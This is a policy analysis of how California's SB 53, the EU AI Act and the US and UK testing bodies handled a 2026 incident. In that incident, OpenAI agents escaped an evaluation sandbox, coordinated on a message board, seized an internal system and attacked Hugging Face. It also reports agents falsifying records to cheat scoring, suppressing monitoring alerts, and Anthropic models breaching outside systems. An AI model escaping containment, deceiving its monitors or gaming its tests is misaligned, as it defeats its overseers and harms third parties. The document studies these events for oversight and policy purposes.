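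Accountability to the public is also limited. From 2027 the emergency office must report to the legislature each year, but with incidents anonymised and combined. The original incident reports are exempt from the public records law. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disagreed, and Fortune (2026) could not get the attorney general's office to confirm or deny that it was investigating. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

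Newsom had called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, began as a stricter bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, complained that California had traded away safety and liability provisions to finish first. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025, she announced that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident and that a new office in the state's financial regulator would oversee them. Illinois has since passed a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out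 that all three also define a critical safety incident identically. New York would therefore get reports much sooner than California, but only of incidents that met the same narrow definition.

### How the break-in came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to an isolated environment. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

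| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8–13 | During training, agents look for ways around limits on their access and begin leaving notes for one another. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices the notes and some of the forbidden access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that they need not stop the run. |
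| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal system, and they shut it down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network. |
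| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible. |
| July 29 | Outside researchers begin work at OpenAI. |

The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not identify whose they were. OpenAI noticed something wrong six days after the attack ended and 22 days after its own monitoring tool raised an alarm. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and reports that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the agents' communication meant.

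OpenAI therefore had the information well before the break-in, but it had not reached people who understood it and could act on it. A duty to report to the state can't fix a company's internal communication, but it might help, because an engineer who knows the company faces a legal deadline has a good reason to tell a superior.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Members of Congress demanded key records from the company, with little success, according to Mission Local.

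### What METR found and could not examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to spend six days on its premises over three visits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had used a shared message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

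Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they began looking for a way to cheat. When OpenAI first described the incident, it thought the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. The outside researchers concluded that the agents had mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on any task. The difference matters because a developer who believed the first account might only hide the answers better. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but most of those already active on the message board quickly joined in.

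The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. At least 20% showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all apparently small experiments. In every case the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scoring system, with no sign that they were trying to fool people.

OpenAI was generous with data. It supplied about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning, and invited the researchers back twice to fill in missing evidence. It also set the limits of the inquiry:

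- The researchers could examine June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.
- They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies.
- They could not query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it off.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although the researchers reported that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

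The researchers also had more material than they could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They found that it made ordinary mistakes and judged the agents too charitably.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge the pressures on them. METR depends on good relations with developers, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators in. They stand by their conclusions but say these pressures affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

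The investigation revealed much about what the agents did but little about what OpenAI did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that it hardly touched on organisational failures or on what the company knew and when. Encode is not neutral, since a California Legislature analysis lists it among SB 53's sponsors, but the terms of the investigation support his complaint. METR itself had called for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work, and it thought such inquiries could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

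### Whether SB 53 required a report

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident clearly did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured and there is no evidence of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The dispute is about the fourth kind, which involves deception.

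Arnold and Llerena, who work on law and AI, examined that provision in July, before METR had published anything. They thought the agents had arguably used deception, but public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's evidence of falsified records strengthens the case considerably. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring system, which is neither a control nor a monitor. The state could answer that false records would mislead anyone who relied on them, including the company's security staff.

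The provision also requires that the behaviour occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking against chosen targets, not to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack another company. Arnold and Llerena also thought the incident arguably met this part of the definition.

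The hardest condition is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries did so, since any improvement in a model's abilities might raise the risk somewhat. But this condition requires increased risk, not harm. Autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the statute lists, and several hundred agents had just done both together. OpenAI's best answer is that the agents lacked the safeguards it uses in its products and that it never intended to release the main model.

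Given METR's findings, the law's text supports a duty to report at least as well as it supports the state's view. A company could still have decided in good faith in July that it had no such duty, and OpenAI may not yet have understood the falsified records. This room for doubt is a serious defect in a reporting law, because officials would need the details of an incident to know whether it was reportable, and they are supposed to get those details from the report.

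No report under SB 53 is publicly known. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that the incident fell outside the law and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. A report may still have been filed confidentially, since such reports are exempt from the public records law.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress when he said so and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but his claim is plausible. The vetoed bill's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and did not require deception. It did require a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument about risk. The compulsory shutdown mechanism would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI's staff were able to stop the evaluation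 on June 27 and decided they didn't need to. An outside auditor might have asked why agents that should have been isolated were exchanging notes, though an annual audit could easily have come too late.

### Anthropic's incidents and a better trigger

Anthropic disclosed four comparable incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it says that its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had tried and failed to keep its agents off the internet, whereas Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

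Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. If that is correct, they fall outside SB 53 even more clearly than OpenAI's, because there was no deception to report. Mission Local notes that the law didn't cover incidents at Meta either. In each case the company decided what to publish, and nobody knows how many similar events other developers have not disclosed.

A simpler rule would require a report whenever an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission. Nobody would have to establish what the system intended, and the rule would have covered both companies' break-ins. It would not have given California any warning, however. For that, the duty would have to begin when a model gets around the limits of its test environment. The deadline would then depend on which event at OpenAI counted as the discovery:

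| Possible date of discovery | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, a team notices forbidden internet access | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27, staff trace an alarm to the evaluation | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5, staff find that agents control an internal system | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20, OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | July 23 | August 4 |

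The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. A 15-day deadline would have produced a useful warning only if it had started in May. A 72-hour deadline starting on any of the three earlier dates would have worked, but one starting on July 5 would have left the state only three days to react. Even a prompt report helps only if somebody at the emergency office can recognise its importance, and OpenAI's own incident leaders had failed to do so.

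A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the legislature never meant SB 53 to cover all of an AI company's cybersecurity problems. The concern is reasonable, because AI models cheat on tests so often that a broad rule could overwhelm a small staff with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden. Companies could combine minor events in periodic reports and send a short notice of a serious event, with details to follow. An agency could adjust the list of reportable events by regulation as it learned which ones mattered, and demand more information when it needed to.

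SB 53 gives California's agencies very little of that flexibility. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. The emergency office may accept an equivalent federal reporting system in place of its own, but it has no general power to redefine an incident.

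In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. In early September Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech called on leading companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three legislators had worked on frontier AI, and their request for voluntary promises suggests that they expected little from the existing laws in the short run. New state laws may also not last, because Congress is considering whether to preempt them.

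### The dismissed researchers

When official reports are this limited, the public depends on insiders. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

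The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect some information, but an evaluator like METR relies on employees to answer its questions frankly, and they may well be more guarded after three colleagues lost their jobs.

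SB 53 would probably offer the researchers limited help. Depending on their duties, they might qualify as employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify. The bigger obstacle is that the law protects disclosures to government authorities, such as the attorney general, and to certain colleagues. METR is neither, so an employee who takes a warning there may not be protected, even if METR is the evaluator best able to understand it. The legislature could extend protection to disclosures made to approved outside evaluators, with rules on confidentiality.

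### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety and security. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint describes models that cheat, disobey instructions, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

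The suit relies on public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community as a whole. Local governments in California have used the same doctrine against companies that once sold lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

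A nuisance suit avoids disputes over SB 53's definitions, because conduct can be a nuisance whether or not it was a reportable incident. The legislature left this option open by providing that SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws. The possible consequences are also much greater than a $1 million penalty. But a judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard for a frontier model, with no statutory standard and little settled science as a guide. An order would bind only OpenAI, and appeals could take years, during which the models would change greatly.

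OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, since a whole industry can be careless. A better argument for restraint is that OpenAI published much of the evidence against itself. If the most open companies are the most likely to be sued, others may disclose less, at least where no law requires disclosure.

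No court has yet tested the allegations. But if the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, including the staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27. METR never had those powers, and SB 53 did not give them to any agency. The European Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the same events under a law that lets it demand information without first going to court.

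## The European Union's AI Act and its enforcement office

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, several powers that California's agencies lack. The Commission can demand internal documents from frontier developers, test their models and order a model off the European market. It has had these powers only since August 2, 2026, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The unit that deals with the most dangerous models has about 40 staff.

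Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and describes strict rules for uses like sorting job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models and places its heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models.

### How "systemic risk" became a list of tasks

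The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, passed the Act in 2024. They made the Commission responsible for the rules on general-purpose AI, and it set up an AI Office inside one of its departments. Independent experts then drafted a Code of Practice, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and finished it in July 2025.

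The Code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act in other ways. But companies that refuse to sign can expect more requests for information and will have to supply more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health, safety or society as a whole. Its binding articles don't mention loss of control, which appears only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose, as one of several possible sources of harm. An official could not tell from this wording whether a company such as OpenAI had complied.

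The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A chip cluster that takes 116 days to reach California's threshold would reach the EU's in less than 12. Officials can check fairly easily whether a model exceeds the threshold, but this only establishes which developers have the extra duties.

Article 55 requires developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company either takes these actions or doesn't, but the Act does not say how much testing is enough or how many days amount to an undue delay.

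The Code answers the second of these questions and part of the first. It requires every signatory to examine four risks, including loss of control, which it describes as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or switch off a model. The signatory must write a safety framework that divides the risk into levels, usually according to what a model can do, and state which levels it would accept. It then tests each model against the framework and sends the AI Office a report by the time of release. After a serious incident, it has two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

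A regulator can therefore check whether a framework exists, whether a report arrived and whether it arrived on time. The level of risk is a different matter, because the developer proposes it. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model that disables its own monitoring in more than one test run in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs would be

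0.999ⁿ

which falls below 5% at about 3,000 runs. The AI Office could reasonably ask to see 3,000 runs without a failure. This example is invented, but it shows the point at which a broad fear becomes a claim that somebody can test.

It also shows that the office would still have to judge what failure rate is acceptable, since one failure in 1,000 might be far too many for a model that performs a million tasks a day. The office would also have to judge whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The calculation assumes that it does, which is doubtful for models that can detect when they are being tested. Unlike any Californian agency, the AI Office may tell a developer that its threshold is too lax, but to use that power it needs engineers who can dispute the developer's technical arguments.

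### The powers in force since August 2

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since August 2026 it can compel them, wherever they have their headquarters, as long as they offer a model in the EU. Christoph describes a sequence that runs from questions to orders:

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it applies |
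|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Require technical documents, model reports and other records | At any time |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | If the documents are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of scientists issues an alert about a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If a developer breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk |
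| Fines (Article 101) | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a breach of the rules or of an order |

A company can also be fined for giving false or incomplete answers, or for refusing access to a model. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a refusal is punishable by itself, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the company was hiding anything.

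The 3% limit exceeds the €15 million limit once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum fine would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph. By comparison, SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. However, the EU calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year. If a developer's revenue had tripled since then, the largest possible fine would be only about 1% of its current revenue.

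Before using its strongest powers, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Competition regulators in the EU use a similar procedure. Binding commitments could produce results much sooner than litigation, which can take years, though Christoph warns that accepting vague assurances would show developers that the office wanted to avoid a fight.

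Withdrawing a model from sale, the most drastic of these measures, would protect Europeans from a chatbot that helped people make weapons. But it would not stop a company from running a dangerous model on its own computers in California, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began. In a case like that, the Commission's influence is indirect and depends on the company wanting to keep its European customers.

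### Staff, money and hiring

Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary widely, mainly because they count different groups of people:

| Figure | Whom it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | The whole office | Autumn 2025 |
| More than 140 | The whole office | June 2026 |
| More than 40 | The AI safety unit | June 2026 |
| 71 | The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance | August 2026 |
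| About 40 extra | Posts expected in those two units | During 2027 |

The earliest of these figures comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the two June figures in answer to a question from a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The last two rows come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

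About 70 of the office's 140 staff supervise frontier developers, because the office has many other jobs. Perhaps 40 of those 70 work mainly on dangers such as loss of control. The office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies, so it has roughly two supervisors for each.

The AI Office's workload is growing. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The package did not change the powers over general-purpose models, but it put the AI Office in charge of products that companies build on their own models and of AI systems inside very large online platforms.

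With 40 more posts, the two units would have about 111 people. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, because the staffing and budget then projected looked inadequate for the office's enforcement work. If Pour Demain was counting roughly the same two units, the Commission would need about 50 more people after 2027 to reach that number. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. Both numbers are informed guesses at best, since nobody has supervised frontier developers in this way before. The Commission would probably learn more about how many people it needs from a single attempt to evaluate a model against its developer's wishes.

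Money is one obstacle. Transformer put the office's budget at €46.5 million, much less than it costs to develop one leading model. Job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very low taxes. That would be a good salary in most European professions, but technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars.

The Commission's rules make recruitment even harder. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and officials feel some pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although probably no rule requires it. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and at least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025.

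The AI Office has recruited some strong people. The safety unit's early staff included an Oxford researcher, an engineer from Google and a specialist from the British institute. The post of lead scientific adviser took much longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024 and it was still vacant in autumn 2025, but by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford.

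The office can also draw on outside experts. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it, can warn it of systemic risks and can supply evaluators. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and in September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These arrangements are sensible, but the panel's members have other jobs, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that they first met in person on November 23. Christoph thinks independent people able to assess a frontier model are even scarcer than the office's own staff.

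### The first requests for information

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, 22 days after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggested. He had found the office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

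Virkkunen described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions about safety covered several subjects:

- how developers protect their models, both physically and online, against theft by people or by an AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
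- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The office separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none at all. Although the requests followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped, the questions about copyright went to the most companies.

Virkkunen said at first that the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. In September, the Commission still wouldn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among those it had sent a formal request. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that she confirmed in October that both had received one, along with several Chinese firms.

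Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on October 9 that the office was asking, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape. That is a much better question than whether a company takes safety seriously, because an engineer can test the answer.

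In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises them, based on a report by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

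It is less clear how well the duty to report incidents has worked so far. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act by late August, according to Euractiv, but no report to California is publicly known. On September 5 OpenAI admitted that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen notes that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, and that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks.

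The date might show whether OpenAI had broken the law. If the Code's longest deadline of 15 days applied, a report that arrived in early September could have been late. The Commission can work out whether it was, but the public can't.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received". The Commission had not announced a finding against either company.

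### Whether the Act covers testing

Any investigation would run into an argument about the Act's exemption for research. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains how the problem arises from the definitions:

1. The Act's duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model.
2. A provider is somebody who places such a model on the EU market.
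3. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
4. A developer was still testing the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and did not intend to release it.
5. So the duties to test that model, secure it and report incidents may never have applied.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays comments that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made to Euronews, which first reported the dispute. Scannell said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from a test. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service just because it escaped.

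An unnamed Commission official argued the opposite to Euronews. "We won't enforce in the testing phase", the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Act could also be enforced by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

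Scannell seems to have the better reading for the unreleased model. Affecting a market is different from placing a product on it, and the virus comparison supports having a rule but doesn't prove that the legislature wrote one. His argument is weaker for the roughly 5% of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI could answer that the test copies had their safeguards switched off and so were not the product on sale, and a court might accept this. Still, a developer's duty to assess the risks of a model on the market should include what the model does without its safeguards, since somebody may remove them.

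The companies could also argue in their defence that the attack took place in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission may find it easier to act on what the companies did after August 2, such as how they answered its questions and whether they repaired their test environments.

If Scannell is right that the Act applies only once a model is placed on the market, it would not cover the period when developers use new models only in-house, possibly as thousands of agents with access to company computers. A developer that never released a model would never be subject to the Act's rules. SB 53 is clearer on this point because its reporting duties explicitly cover internal use.

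Parliament and the Council could close the gap with an amendment. A narrow one might leave ordinary research alone and apply the duties on containment, security and incident reporting as soon as a model in training passed the computing threshold. This would barely affect universities, since very few could afford to train such a model. But the amendment would take time. Until it passed, the Commission would have to rely on its contested interpretation, which the companies could challenge in the EU's courts.

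### Critics of the pace and the Commission's reply

Voss is among the sharpest critics, although he belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Voss considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such fast changes and enforcement "not on the level" he would like. The same issue summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which described the Act as a cautionary tale. According to the investigation, fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, and a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

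Three nonprofits, including Pour Demain, argue in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers report about themselves, so the EU needs its own means of verifying claims about computing power and test results. The letter's supporters include the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The nonprofits also ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Verification seems the more urgent demand, because both a fine and a decision not to impose one would be easy to contest if nobody could check the figures behind them.

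The Commission replies that it is using its powers and that they are strong enough. "The AI Act is fully enforced", Regnier told reporters on September 11, and is no longer just rules on paper. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) summarizes the EU's argument that the law works because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under the threat of massive fines or bans.

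Regnier's claim is premature if enforcement means making companies change what they do. By early December the Commission had asked questions and read answers, and it would be unfair to expect much more after four months. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law, against X, within months, and none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the cases still changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to investigate them.

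AI models change much faster than social networks. At the rate METR measured in November, time horizons grew about 1.9-fold in the 102 days between the first requests and Bloomberg's report, and would grow about tenfold over a year-long investigation. By then, a final decision might concern a model that nobody uses any more.

The decision could still be useful, since an order to keep test agents off the internet would also apply to the next model. Binding commitments could require the same thing and would be quicker to obtain than a judgment. The Commission should probably prioritize those commitments over a fine for the events of July.

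The European Parliament and the courts can oversee the AI Office through the Commission. The Parliament can question the Commission and, by a two-thirds vote, dismiss it, and the courts can review its decisions. Parliamentary questions can work on a small scale. The Polish member who asked about staff obtained figures that critics now use against the Commission. But members can't judge the office's handling of OpenAI without knowing what OpenAI told it, and little of that is public. The Commission could publish the number of incidents, the dates of the reports and the names of any companies that failed to answer, even if the replies describe security flaws.

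The Commission also has a conflict of interest that resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's. It supervises AI developers while running programmes to build computing centres and speed up the use of AI in Europe. The AI Office itself works on innovation as well as enforcement. Von der Leyen and her colleagues have to weigh a strict decision against the harm it might do to European industry and relations with Washington. A separate agency would be better protected from that pressure, but the EU would need a new law to create one, and the agency would have to recruit from the same small group of European engineers that the AI Office is struggling to hire.

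## The American and British government testing bodies

The EU's AI Office has strong powers but only about 40 people in its safety unit. Britain has a larger team of testers, but they cannot order a company to do anything. The United States has a much smaller team, also without powers, although the leading frontier developers are American.

The American and British governments each set up a testing body called the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025 and is part of the science ministry. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and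 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Legal basis, money and staff

Neither body was created by statute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies more than 100 AI tasks, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, according to the GAO. The US centre survived because the new administration chose to keep it, but any administration could close it. A bill before Congress would establish the centre in law.

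ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The American figure matches the official one, since Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer gives the British institute almost six times as much. The two ratios sound different but imply similar British budgets:

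8 × $10 million = $80 million

6 × $15 million = $90 million

Both ratios come from journalists, not official British accounts, so $80 million to $90 million is a rough estimate. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one. If so, it has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing, contractors and pay.

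Pay is a serious problem for the US government. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules make the government uncompetitive with industry. Divestment rules can require officials to sell shares that pose a conflict of interest, which is sensible but expensive for an engineer whose savings are in an AI company. Job advertisements for the British institute in 2025 offered technical staff an allowance on top of their civil service salary, and the institute can recruit from nearly any country. The US centre has still attracted some excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who was its head of AI safety in July and once led alignment research on OpenAI's models.

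Developers voluntarily let both bodies test their models. In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to work with both governments to test its frontier models and their safeguards. According to UK AISI, the British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data.

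### A published evaluation from each

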